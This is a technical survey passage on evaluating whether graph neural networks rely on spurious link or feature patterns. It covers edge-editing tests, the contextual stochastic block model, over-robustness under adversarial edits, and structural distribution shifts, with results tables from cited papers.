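The first cross-class link lowers accuracy by 12 points. The first 7 points of that drop bring accuracy down to the features-only level, removing the benefit the links had provided. The other 5 points are harm, because they take accuracy below that level. With three cross-class links, the two classes have identical averages, so accuracy falls to chance.

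Cross-class links lower accuracy by 8 points more than random links do at one edit per node, 19 more at two and 32 more at three. A classifier that was merely sensitive to disturbance would lose similar amounts with both kinds of link, so this one uses the rule that neighbours usually share a class. The drop can't show whether that rule is spurious, because that depends on the choice of environments.

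Xia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a generated graph. It has 1,000 nodes in two equal classes, and each node has 50 features drawn from a normal distribution that differs between the classes. Pairs of one type (same-class or cross-class) are linked with a probability of 0.5%, and pairs of the other type with a probability of 0.05%. They trained GNNs with 20 labelled nodes per class, then tested them on graphs in which these probabilities moved step by step to 0.25% and 0.3% respectively. Accuracy fell for all four GNNs (a GCN, a GAT, APPNP and GCNII).

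Intentionally or not, the design controls for average degree, since the expected number of links per node is about 2.75 at both ends. The paper's wording assigns the higher starting probability to cross-class pairs, so homophily rises from 0.09 to 0.54. If that probability applies to same-class pairs instead, homophily falls from 0.91 to 0.45. Either way, the links start out very informative and end up almost useless, since random links in a graph with two equal-sized classes give a homophily of 0.5.

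An unfamiliar average degree therefore can't explain the decline. Lost information can, because even an ideal classifier would do worse once the links are so weakly related to the class. The comparison doesn't include a features-only network, which would have shown whether the GNNs' accuracy fell below what the features alone could support. Retraining a GNN at each step would also help, since its decline would measure the accuracy lost because the links are less informative, and the gap between it and the original classifier would measure how much more is lost by relying on an outdated pattern.

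### Shuffling features and links separately

Some experiments destroy the features or the links across a whole dataset. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, did both on GossipCop and PolitiFact, two collections of news stories and their spread on Twitter. Each story is a graph whose root is the article and whose other nodes are the users who shared it. The task is to label the whole graph as real or fake, which is graph classification rather than node classification.

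The paper compares five GNNs with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which here averages the features of all nodes and ignores the links. On GossipCop, the MLP scored 90.8%, four of the GNNs scored between 91.2% and 91.7%, and the fifth, which receives the text features a second time, scored 96.1%. On PolitiFact, the MLP scored 74.3%, above the GCN's 70.5%. The paper's text gives different MLP scores, 93.9% on GossipCop and 80.9% on PolitiFact, so some of these figures are unreliable. With either set of MLP scores, the links add little accuracy for most models.

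Rewiring the links at random left every model above 90% accuracy on GossipCop and most well above 70% on PolitiFact. Shuffling node features across the dataset reduced the GAT and GraphSAGE, another common GNN, to chance on GossipCop, while the GCN and one other GNN still reached about 80%.

Karn and Jensen suggest that the two GNNs reached that 80% by picking up on the size or density of the graphs, which correlates with the label, rather than by understanding how news spreads. Destroying one source of information doesn't prove that the classifier uses the source the tester had in mind.

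In the news graphs, more than 75% of nodes are directly linked to the article, so most graphs are close to a star, and rewiring them changes little that distinguishes real from fake news. Karn and Jensen also generated graphs with more informative links, in which one class consists of densely linked groups and the other of stars. On these graphs, shuffling the features reduced the MLP to chance, while the GNNs stayed fairly accurate. This shows that GNNs can use structure when it is informative, so the weak effect on the news graphs is unlikely to come from a general inability to use links.

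Karn and Jensen plot accuracy during training for each kind of shuffled data, so they appear to have retrained the models after shuffling. Such a test shows whether a model can do without the original links, but not whether a model trained on those links uses them. If words and links carry the same information, a classifier may use both, and retraining it without the links lets it learn to use the words instead. Shuffling the links only at test time would reveal whether the original classifier relied on them.

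Liu, Cantürk and colleagues applied the same idea to 49 datasets in 2022. They measured a GNN's performance under 13 changes to each dataset, six to the features and seven to the links, and called the list of relative scores a sensitivity profile. The changes to links included removing all of them, rewiring half of them while preserving degrees, and cutting the graph into small pieces. Profiles from six GNNs had pairwise correlations above 0.9, so the results depend more on the dataset than on the model.

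In all 25 datasets where training and test nodes share one graph, changing the links had little effect. This is surprising because in Kipf and Welling's results on Cora, the network without links did 26 points worse. The measure may explain some of the difference. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how well a model ranks nodes for each class. A model can rank nodes well and still choose the wrong class for many of them. Kipf and Welling also trained on only 20 labels per class, which makes it hard to learn from words alone.

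On some of these datasets, accuracy changed little when either the features or the links alone were removed. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that each can substitute for the other. Removing only the links from such a dataset would show little effect even if the links predict the labels well. A better design tests all four combinations of intact or shuffled features and intact or shuffled links. If accuracy drops sharply only when both are shuffled, the two are redundant.

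In another group, performance fell when the features were removed but recovered when each node's degree replaced them. Degree alone can therefore carry much of the information about a label, which is one more reason to match degrees in the random control.

### Generated features whose status is known

With real links, a tester has to argue about which ones are spurious. Wu and colleagues avoided the argument in 2022 by generating the spurious part of the input. Their experiment changes node features and leaves the links alone, so it is neighbouring evidence and not a test of edge edits. For both Cora and Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers often buy together, they did the following:

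1. Feed the original features X₁ and the links to a GNN with random weights, and use its top-scoring class as each node's new label Y. There are ten classes, which replace the original subjects or product types.
2. Feed Y and an environment number to a second random GNN, whose output is the spurious features X₂.
3. Join X₁ and X₂ to form the input. Use ten environment numbers to make ten graphs, one for training, one for validation and eight for testing.

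X₁ and the links fully determine the labels, so an ideal classifier does not need X₂. But X₂ comes from the labels, so it also predicts them within any one environment.

Wu and colleagues trained a GCN on all the features, using either ordinary training (ERM) or EERM, and then removed the spurious features, X₂, when making predictions on the training graph. Accuracy fell much more with ERM than with EERM. They conclude that ERM exploits the spurious features and that EERM reduces this. They concede that X₂ contains real information about the label, so even a good method may use it to some extent.

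The experiment satisfies the first premise better than most, because the tester knows exactly which inputs are spurious. But it lacks a control for general disturbance. A classifier trained with X₂ may do badly without it just because the input is unfamiliar, and EERM may make a classifier less sensitive to unfamiliar input of any kind. Removing an equal number of other features would help to test this. Shuffling X₂ between nodes would be better, because it would keep the values familiar but remove their association with the label.

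Wu and colleagues also varied the network that generated the data, using a GCN, a simplified GCN (SGC) and a GAT. EERM had higher average test accuracy than ERM with all three. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a match between the generator and the classifier, which was always a GCN.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, repeated the comparison with more methods. Their own method, GRM, generates a new version of each node's neighbourhood that is meant to keep only stable information. MMD trains a classifier to produce similar representations in different environments, and in this experiment it used environments generated by EERM. These are the accuracies on the eight Cora test graphs:

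| Method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.0% | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| EERM | 68.0% | 70.5% | 72.6% |
| MMD | 52.4% | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| GRM | 74.2% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

The averages on Amazon-Photo were 88.6% for ERM, 91.8% for EERM and 92.7% for GRM, so EERM still outperformed ERM in 2025, but by only 2 to 3 points.

Differences in accuracy between test graphs can also indicate reliance on spurious features. Wu and colleagues describe ten graphs that have the same X₁, links and labels, and differ only in X₂. A classifier that ignored X₂ would score the same on all of them, apart from any randomness in its predictions. GRM has the best average accuracy, but it varies by 15 points across the graphs, so GRM still seems to depend on X₂. MMD's accuracy varies by 34 points even though it beats ERM on average, so a gain in average accuracy does not show that a method has stopped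 using spurious features.

Similar accuracy across test environments doesn't show that a model relies little on X₂, either. ERM's accuracy varies by only 6 points, yet Wu and colleagues' removal test suggests that ERM relies on X₂ more than EERM does. X₂ may lower ERM's accuracy by a similar amount in every environment.

### Varying the amount of spurious information

Wu and colleagues' design offers no simple way to vary the strength of the shift, because it places X₁ and X₂ side by side in the input. For the Cora-Mix dataset, Wang, Tan and colleagues made the label-related and environment-related features the same length and blended them. The bias ratio is the weight on the environment-related features, so at a ratio of 0.1 they would make up a tenth of the blend.

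Every method became less accurate as the ratio of environment-related information in the blend rose, with an especially sharp drop between 0 and 0.1. GRM did best, particularly between 0.5 and 0.9. The paper attributes the decline to spurious features, but raising the ratio also reduces the label-related information. At 0.9, only a tenth of the blend is label-related, so a classifier could do badly without having learned any spurious association.

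The early drop is better evidence of reliance. At a ratio of 0.1, the useful features keep nine-tenths of their weight, so lost information is a less likely explanation. The classifier may still be sensitive to added noise in general. To distinguish this from reliance on spurious features, a second version of Cora-Mix could blend in noise unrelated to the label or the environment at the same ratios.

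In *Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) come close to such a control, although they didn't present it as one. They added features to Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and a social network of music listeners, and increased the number of added features from 20 to 160. A random network generates these features from noise centred on the environment number. Unlike Wu and colleagues' X₂, they don't depend on the labels, so they are irrelevant rather than spurious.

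All the methods tested lost accuracy as the number of features grew. A classifier can therefore do worse when someone changes features that never predicted the label. It may have learned chance correlations in the training data, or the unfamiliar values may have disrupted its calculations. Sun and colleagues also add the noise to other generated features that do depend on the label, so it obscures useful information.

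Comparing this decline with Cora-Mix's can't show how much of either comes from reliance, because the experiments differ in their features, number of training environments and methods. Measuring that would require adding both kinds of generated features to the same graph, at the same scale, and using the same classifier.

### Evidence from inside the network

Some researchers look for spurious information in a network's internal representations instead of its accuracy. Sun and colleagues, for example, plot the representations that their method learns from random walks, paths that repeatedly step to a neighbouring node. They conclude that the method reduces spurious correlations because representations from walks of different lengths form clearly separate groups. The plots show that the representations differ, but not what information they contain or whether the classifier uses it.

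Mutual information, a more precise measure, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. High mutual information between a representation and a spurious feature shows that the feature is available to the classifier, but not that the classifier uses it. For example, suppose a representation z contains two independent yes-or-no values, a stable one (r) and a spurious one (s), each equally likely to be yes or no. The mutual information between z and s is one bit, but if the final layer gives s a weight of zero, the classifier doesn't rely on s.

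A low value can hide reliance on a spurious pattern. Suppose that z contains only s and that half of the nodes have the pattern in both environments. Suppose also that the pattern goes with the neural-network label 90% of the time in training but only 40% in the test data. The distribution of z is the same in both environments, so z contains no information about the environment, but any classifier that uses z relies entirely on the spurious pattern.

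Wu and colleagues' theory uses a better quantity, I(y; e | z), the information that the environment e adds about the label y once the representation z is known. It is zero if z predicts the label the same way in every environment. If 10% of papers without the pattern are about neural networks in training and 60% in the test data, mirroring the papers with the pattern, and each environment supplies half of the data, the quantity is 0.21 bits. This positive value correctly reflects the unstable relation between s and the label.

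The conditional mutual information I(y; e | z) between the label y and the environment e, given the representation z, measures instability rather than reliance, because it doesn't take the final layer into account. If z contained a stable value r that predicted the label imperfectly, as well as the spurious part s, I(y; e | z) could remain above zero even when the final layer ignored s. A fall in mutual information during training would therefore show that the representation is becoming more stable or losing information, but not how much accuracy had depended on s. Measuring I(y; e | z) also requires labelled data from several environments.

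Zhang and Dai define a spurious feature as one that correlates with a label but can't help to predict it correctly. A correlation between a representation and the model's score for a class can establish at most the first of these conditions, because a stable, useful feature would produce the same correlation.

Intervening on a node's representation z would test reliance more directly. The tester could swap the spurious component of z between nodes with different labels, keep the rest of z fixed, and count how many predictions change. For the random control, the tester could swap a component of similar size that is unrelated to the label. This test requires isolating the spurious component, but a GNN usually mixes it with the other information from a node's neighbours.

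## When an edit changes the correct label

Testers normally score predictions on an edited graph against the original graph's labels. In Cora, an edit can make a paper's links support a different label from the stored one, even though deleting a citation doesn't change what the paper is about. This makes the original labels less reliable for scoring, because a classifier has only words and links to predict from.

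### Four neighbours as evidence

Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes, half in class A and half in class B. Two nodes are linked with probability p = 0.63% if they are in the same class and q = 0.15% if they are not. A new node joins with three neighbours in class A and one in class B. Its features carry no information about its class.

A link to a class-A node is p/q = 4.2 times as likely if the new node is also in class A. With a neighbours in class A and b in class B, and allowing for the absent links as well, the odds are

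odds(A : B) = [p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]^(a − b) = 4.22^(a − b)

| Cross-class links added | Neighbours in A and B | Odds, A : B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 17.8 : 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 4.2 : 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 : 4.2 | 19% |

Adding two links produces a tie, and adding three makes class B the better answer. Deleting a link to a class-A node changes the odds by the same factor as adding a link to a class-B node.

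Informative features increase the number of edge edits needed to change the correct label. If each class's features follow a normal distribution and the two means are K standard deviations apart, a node at the mean of its own class gets log-odds of K²/2 from its features, compared with 1.44 from one link. Its features provide as much evidence as about a third of a link at K = 1, 1.4 links at K = 2 and 3.1 links at K = 3.

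The 19% in the last row is the probability of A if all seven links arose in the ordinary way. Someone who knew that an editor had just added three cross-class links would put it at 49%, because the node is about equally likely to be a class-A node that started with three A neighbours and one B, or a class-B node that started with four B neighbours and no A. The "correct label" after an edit can therefore mean either the stored label or the best prediction for someone who doesn't know about the edit.

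### The contextual stochastic block model

The example is a small case of the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM). This random-graph model draws each node's class, then its features from a normal distribution centred on the class mean, then its links with probabilities p and q. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used the model in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* to measure how often edits change the best prediction.

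When the model that generates the graphs is known, the optimal classifier can be computed. It picks a node's most likely class given the features, the links and the other nodes' labels. This classifier serves as the reference, so if its prediction for a node changes after an edit, the node's correct label counts as changed.

They chose p and q to match Cora's average numbers of same-class and cross-class neighbours, about 3.2 and 0.7. For each value of K they generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes and tested 1,000 new nodes on each, adding them one at a time. Their editor then linked each new node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. The last four columns give the share of test nodes for which this changed the best prediction.

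| K | Optimal accuracy, features only | Optimal accuracy, features and links | 1 link added | 2 links added | 3 links added | Node's degree + 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

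If links matter to the prediction, even a small budget of edge edits breaks, for many nodes, the assumption that labels stay the same. At K = 5, links hardly matter, and few best predictions change.

These percentages count nodes, with one edited graph for each, although Gosch and colleagues describe them as lower bounds on how common such edited graphs are within a budget. The edits are cross-class additions, which change the best prediction at least as fast as any other edits. Less targeted edits change it less often. In the four-neighbour example, three links to random nodes would make B the better answer only if all three went to class-B nodes, which happens one time in eight.

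### Over-robustness

If a classifier and the reference agree on a node before an edit, four outcomes are possible afterwards:

| | Classifier's prediction stays | Classifier's prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's prediction stays | Correct | Adversarial example |
| Reference's prediction changes | Over-robustness | Correct |

Ordinary robustness tests count both cells in the left-hand column as successes. Gosch and colleagues measure the share of this apparent success that is over-robustness:

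R_over = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

R(f) is the number of edits that classifier f withstands at each node, divided by the node's degree and then averaged over nodes. R(f, g) is calculated the same way, but the count also stops when the prediction of reference g changes. In the four-neighbour example, the reference withstands two added links if a tie counts as no change. A GCN whose prediction changed only at the fifth link would withstand four, so its over-robustness would be 1 − 2/4 = 50%.

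The next table gives their results for K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The first editor links nodes with similar features. DICE here only adds cross-class links. Nettack chooses edits around a single node using a simplified GCN as its surrogate, and GR-BCD uses the gradient of the classifier under attack.

| Classifier | Similar-feature links | DICE | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
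| Features-only network | 35.6% | 35.0% | 26.4% | – |
| GCN | 30.3% | 29.2% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 13.4% | 5.4% | – |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

A features-only network ignores every edge edit, so its over-robustness is the maximum that an editor of the first two kinds can reveal. The GCN and GAT come close to this maximum. Stronger attacks reveal less over-robustness because they often change a GNN's prediction before the reference's prediction changes.

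Label propagation predicts a node's class by spreading known labels along edges. Adding it to the GCN lowered over-robustness and raised accuracy on unedited graphs from 71.5% to 86.1% at K = 0.5.

That improvement suggests that some of the GCN's over-robustness comes from missing information. The reference uses the neighbours' labels, while a standard GNN receives only their features. At K = 0.5, a neighbour at its class mean shifts the odds by a factor of 4.22 if its label is known, but by only about 8% if its class must be inferred from its own features alone. The first editor also picked neighbours that resembled the node's own class. Keeping the original prediction may therefore be reasonable given the GCN's input, even though a better-informed classifier would change it.

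Correcting for changed labels can reverse a ranking of classifiers. Under DICE, an ordinary robustness score put label propagation last by a wide margin. After the correction, label propagation was the most robust method for K up to 0.5. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary and corrected scores ranked the classifiers in much the same order, so the problem mainly affects weak attacks such as DICE.

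Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and this kind of robustness don't conflict in classifying a newly added node, because the optimal classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples. But a useless classifier that always predicts the opposite of the optimal one also has no such examples, since the definitions only cover nodes on which the two agree before the edit. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on the unedited graph alongside robustness scores.

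### Evidence from Cora-ML and other real graphs

Nobody knows the process that generated a real citation network, so Gosch and colleagues couldn't measure over-robustness there directly. Instead, they counted how many links to papers from one other class they could add before a GCN's prediction changed. They withheld the test papers from training, so the GCN couldn't have memorised their original links.

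On Cora-ML, most predictions stayed the same even after a paper gained several times as many links as it originally had. The median paper with one original link could gain more than ten before its prediction changed. With only 20 training labels per class, such papers could gain more than 40 links on average on all four citation networks tested, although this figure uses whichever other class took the most links to reach.

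Adding label propagation made the GCN's predictions easier to change but barely affected its accuracy on Cora-ML (86.7% with it, 87.1% without). Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. On CSBM graphs with K up to 3, the best possible prediction changes, on average, after no more edits than the node has links, so a prediction that withstands ten times that many edits looks too resistant.

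But a paper's words may identify its subject well enough to outweigh ten misleading citations, in which case the GCN's prediction should stay the same. The label-propagation result doesn't show whether this is so, because making predictions easier to change is an improvement only if they should change.

### Consequences for a reliance test

The optimal classifier does badly in an edge-editing test. At K = 1, it scores 91.7% on unedited graphs, but adding three cross-class links per node changes its prediction for 47% of nodes and lowers its accuracy on the stored labels to below 50%. The best features-only classifier stays at 68.4%. Ranking classifiers by the smallest drop in accuracy would favor the features-only classifier, even though it is 23 points less accurate on unedited graphs.

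The drop in accuracy shows that the optimal classifier relies on links, but not that this reliance is a mistake. Accuracy below the features-only level does not show a mistake either, because even the optimal classifier can fall below that level when the edited links are misleading about the stored labels.

Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an ordinary social-media account and tries to stay undetected. The takeover changes the account's correct label, and the account's new links are evidence of the takeover. A classifier that still predicts "ordinary user" would be wrong, but it would look robust when scored against the stored label.

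Where a reference classifier exists, the tester can use its predictions to separate edits that change a node's correct label from edits that don't, and report the two groups of test nodes separately. New errors count against the tested classifier on nodes where the reference's prediction stays the same, while unchanged predictions count against it on nodes where the reference's prediction changes.

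### Adversarial training with outdated labels

Adversarial training edits the training graph to raise the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier to predict the original labels, even when an edit has changed the correct label. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* argues that this teaches a GNN wrong associations between structure and labels.

For images, the method amounts to minimising

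max over x′ of KL( p(y | x), p_θ(y | x′) )

where p is the true distribution, p_θ is the classifier's and x′ is a slightly altered copy of image x. The target is sensible because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. For a node with features x and neighbourhood S, the corresponding expression is

max over Ŝ of KL( p(y | x, S), p_θ(y | x, Ŝ) )

The target still comes from the old neighbourhood S, but the classifier receives the edited one, Ŝ. In the four-neighbour example, the target stays at 95% for class A after three cross-class edges are added. A classifier that gives the correct 19% receives a penalty of 1.37, while one that still gives 95% receives none. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards over-robustness.

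This argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how many edits change the best prediction. Attacks tend to target nodes with few links, so the paper recommends limits for each node or edge to make training on edited graphs work.

The paper's own method avoids retraining the classifier on edited graphs by treating the editor's links as coming from a different distribution than the original links. It trains a GCN on the original graph and freezes it. It then uses PGD to generate several edited graphs and trains a small network on each to distinguish added links from original ones. At test time, the method deletes every link that any of these networks flags, and the frozen GCN classifies the nodes of the cleaned graph.

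On Cora with a 15% budget, PGD lowered a plain GCN's accuracy to 66.4%, while accuracy with the detectors was 81.6%. Another table in the paper gives 73.4% to 76.8% for the method at the same budget, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When the attack used only links that the detectors missed, accuracy was 76.5%. No edits were removed in that case, so links resembling the originals do less damage to a plain GCN as well.

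The detectors don't solve the problem of changed labels. They restore something close to the original graph, which helps if the added links are false but discards evidence if the links are genuine, as with the stolen account. They also complicate a reliance test, because the score may stay steady only because the detectors deleted the edits. Testing whether the GCN itself relies on links requires switching the detectors off.

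### What each safeguard guarantees

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the whole graph | A limited total number of edits | All the edits can fall around a few nodes |
| Budget for each node | A limited number of edits around each node | One edit can be enough to change the best prediction |
| Fixed degrees | Every node keeps its number of links | Neighbours can all change class |
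| Homophily limit | The chosen measure stays within a range | Evidence about single nodes can still reverse |
| Fixed class counts among neighbours | The same best prediction in a CSBM | On real graphs, some neighbours are stronger evidence than others |
| Reference classifier | The same best prediction under the reference's assumptions | The assumptions may be wrong |
| Labels generated from features alone | The same label after any link edit | The data are artificial |

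Keeping node degrees fixed does little to prevent the correct label from changing, because the degree-preserving swaps described earlier can replace same-class links with cross-class ones. In the four-neighbour example, one such swap produces a tie, and a second makes the odds 17.8 to 1 in favour of B. Changing the label therefore takes fewer steps with these swaps than with added links alone.

Gosch and colleagues show that choosing links whose ends have matching degrees also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. They also ran Nettack on random graphs in which a few nodes have very many links, with and without its check on the degree distribution, and found that over-robustness barely changed.

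Chen and colleagues' homophily measure compares a node's features with those of its neighbours. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that a large graph will usually contain nodes of class B whose features look like those of class A. Linking a class-A node to these nodes can change the best prediction for it while hardly affecting the measure. A limit on the share of same-label links across the whole graph has another weakness, because a loss around one node can cancel a gain around another.

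A stricter constraint fixes how many neighbours each node has in each class. In a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), links affect the odds only through the difference between a node's neighbour counts in the two classes, so replacing a neighbour with another from the same class leaves the best prediction unchanged. But edits under this constraint can't test whether a classifier relies on homophily. The constraint suits tests of narrower patterns, such as citations to particular textbooks.

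Labels generated from features by a fixed rule give the strongest guarantee, because no link edit can change the label or the best prediction. The features must determine the label exactly. At K = 5, the features alone identify the class 99.3% of the time, but edits at the largest budget in the earlier table still change the best prediction for 9.1% of nodes. The rule also must not use the links. Wu and colleagues generated labels with a random GNN that used both features and links, so anyone editing links in that dataset would have to rerun the GNN to get the new labels.

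### Real datasets without a reference classifier

Real datasets come without an exact reference classifier. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* makes a similar point about Gosch and colleagues' approach, noting that optimal classifiers are often infeasible on real data. A test on real graphs may therefore have to use the stored labels, but the lack of a reference is no reason to think the best prediction stays the same after an edit.

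How a dataset was labelled can sometimes show whether an edit changes the correct label. If annotators assigned each paper's subject by reading the paper, they would assign the same subject after any edit to its citations, so the stored label stays correct. But an edit to an account's trading links could change its correct label if investigators labelled accounts as fraudulent partly because of whom they traded with. Even when the stored label stays correct, as it does for the papers, it may not be the best prediction from the edited graph.

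A rough calculation can help find edits that may have changed the correct label. Cora's papers average 3.16 neighbours in their own subject and 0.74 in the other six combined. If the seven subjects were equally large and all links independent, each link would favour the neighbour's subject over any other by about 26 to 1. If an edit then left a neural networks paper with three neighbours in its own subject and four in genetic algorithms, its words would have to favour neural networks over genetic algorithms by more than 26 to 1 for the original label to remain the best prediction.

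Related papers tend to cite the same works, so links are not independent and 26 to 1 is probably too high. A tester could repeat the calculation with several lower values and set aside the nodes whose best prediction changes under any of them. This would show whether the test's result depends on the doubtful nodes, though it wouldn't prove that the remaining ones are safe.

A reference trained on the original graph has a more serious problem. In the invented textbook example, it would learn that papers citing certain statistics textbooks are about probabilistic methods. When the editor swapped those citations, the reference's prediction would change, so the tester would conclude that the correct label had changed too and miss the reliance the test was meant to detect. To avoid this, the reference has to leave out the textbook citations or learn from environments where they don't predict the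 subject.

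## Whether generated shifts predict behaviour on real ones

A test on edited graphs is useful in practice only if classifiers that fail it also tend to fail when real data change by date, place or kind of node. Few papers check this directly by scoring the same classifiers on both edited graphs and real shifts, so most of the evidence comes from splits of unedited graphs and from classifiers trained on edited ones.

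### Splitting a graph instead of editing it

In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues rank all nodes by a structural property, train on nodes from one end of the ranking and test on nodes from the other. This creates a shift without changing any links.

Two of their three properties come from PageRank, the share of time a reader would spend at each node when following links at random and sometimes jumping elsewhere:

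π = (1 − α)AD⁻¹π + αp

D holds the nodes' degrees, α is the probability of a jump, and p is the probability distribution over where jumps land. For the popularity split, a jump is equally likely to land on any node, and training uses the nodes with the highest scores. For the locality split, every jump returns to the most popular node, so training uses the region around it.

In the density split, the training set consists of the nodes with the highest clustering coefficients. The coefficient is c = 2γ/(d(d − 1)), where d is a node's number of neighbours and γ is the number of links among them. In the chain of five papers, c is 0 everywhere. Adding the link 3–5 creates a triangle, which raises c to 1 for papers 4 and 5 and to one third for paper 3.

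In the main experiment, half of the nodes count as familiar and half as shifted. The table gives the average drop in accuracy from familiar to shifted test nodes for an ordinary GCN on eight datasets. The drops are relative, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as 5%.

| Share of nodes counted as shifted | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
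| 10% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

The split by distance from one node is the hardest in the first row and the easiest in the last. When the familiar region covers 90% of the graph, the classifier has seen almost every kind of neighbourhood, so distance from that node hardly matters. In the popularity and density splits, a smaller shifted group contains only the most extreme nodes. The ranking of shifts by difficulty therefore depends on what share of the graph the tester treats as familiar, much as an editor's apparent strength depends on how many edges it may change.

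Bazhenov and colleagues also compared six training methods on seven of the datasets. The table shows each method's average rank on shifted nodes when half the nodes are shifted, where 1 is best.

| Method | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Ensemble | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| EERM | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| DANN | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
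| CORAL | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Mixup trains on blends of pairs of nodes, and the ensemble combines several GNNs that start from different random weights. Neither has a special way of handling shifts in graphs, but both did better than EERM, which trains on edited graphs, and DANN and CORAL, which are designed to make representations similar across groups of nodes. The comparison isn't fully even, because ordinary training and the ensemble ran in the paper's own code while the other four methods ran in the GOOD benchmark's code.

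Average ranks also hide large differences between datasets. EERM scored higher than ordinary training on shifted nodes in the locality split of Citeseer (62.0% against 57.0%) but lower on CoraML (70.0% against 72.1%).

The size of the drop can be misleading too. On CoraML's density split, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 77.3% with ordinary training and from 86.9% to 79.1% with EERM. EERM's drop is about half as large, mostly because it was less accurate on the familiar nodes. On the shifted nodes, it was less than 2 points more accurate than ordinary training.

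### Control, realism and labels

| | Editing links | Splitting an unedited graph |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The tester chooses the links and compares the same nodes before and after | The tester chooses one property, but others change with it, and the comparison is between different nodes |
| Realism | The edited graph may be unlike any real one | Every neighbourhood is real, but the division may not match a real change |
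| Labels | The stored label may no longer be the best prediction | Every label still goes with its original links |

The lack of control matters most for the locality split. The split noticeably changes the proportions of some classes, and shifted nodes are nearly twice as far from each other as familiar ones. A drop in accuracy could come from either difference, or from words that are more common in one part of the graph, so it can't show that the classifier relied on a particular link pattern.

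The artificial splits that Bazhenov and colleagues use partly resemble real ones. In the arXiv citation network, older papers have had more time to collect citations, so a split by date also separates papers by PageRank, as the popularity split does. The density split matches real splits less consistently. Its training nodes have higher clustering coefficients than the other nodes, which is also true in a protein network split by species, but the opposite is true in a product network split by sales rank. Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts are synthetic and that natural ones would be preferable where they exist.

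Edge editing can help explain a loss of accuracy on a real shift. Suppose a classifier is less accurate on recent papers, which have fewer citations within their own subject. A tester could edit the links of older papers until they have the same number and mix of neighbours as recent ones. If the classifier then loses about as much accuracy on the edited older papers, the change in links can account for the loss. If it loses much less, something else must have changed, such as the vocabulary.

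### EERM on changes of place and date

Training on edited graphs provides indirect evidence. If the edits resemble real shifts in relevant ways, training a classifier on them should improve its performance on real shifts. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2022 on four datasets made without their graph editors.

To test a change of place, models were trained on one network of Twitch users and tested on five others. EERM beat ordinary training in most cases, by up to 7.0% in the area under the ROC curve. GCNs were also trained on three university Facebook networks at a time and tested on three more. Each cell below gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with EERM, and the standard deviation between runs.

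| Training networks | Penn | Brown | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Caltech, Amherst | 50.5 ± 1.1, 50.6 ± 0.3 | 54.5 ± 3.9, 56.7 ± 0.2 | 53.2 ± 4.5, 55.6 ± 0.8 |
| Bingham, Duke, Princeton | 50.2 ± 0.7, 50.7 ± 0.8 | 50.4 ± 4.6, 52.8 ± 3.4 | 50.2 ± 5.8, 53.8 ± 4.9 |
| WashU, Brandeis, Carnegie | 50.8 ± 0.2, 51.5 ± 0.9 | 54.6 ± 4.8, 55.2 ± 3.2 | 56.3 ± 0.1, 56.1 ± 0.4 |

EERM is ahead in eight of the nine cells, all but Texas with the third training set, and its average lead over all nine is 1.4 points. The largest gain is 3.6 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 7.2%, and it is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. There are only two classes, so if they are of similar size, an accuracy of 50% to 57% is not far above guessing. These classifiers had learned little that carried over to another university, with or without edited graphs.

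To test a shift in date, the classifiers were trained on arXiv papers from before 2011 and tested on later ones, which were kept out of the graph during training. GPR-GNN is a network that learns how much weight to give information from nodes at each distance.

| Publication years | GraphSAGE, ERM | GraphSAGE, EERM | GPR-GNN, ERM | GPR-GNN, EERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 42.1 ± 1.4 | 41.6 ± 0.7 | 47.3 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 0.5 |
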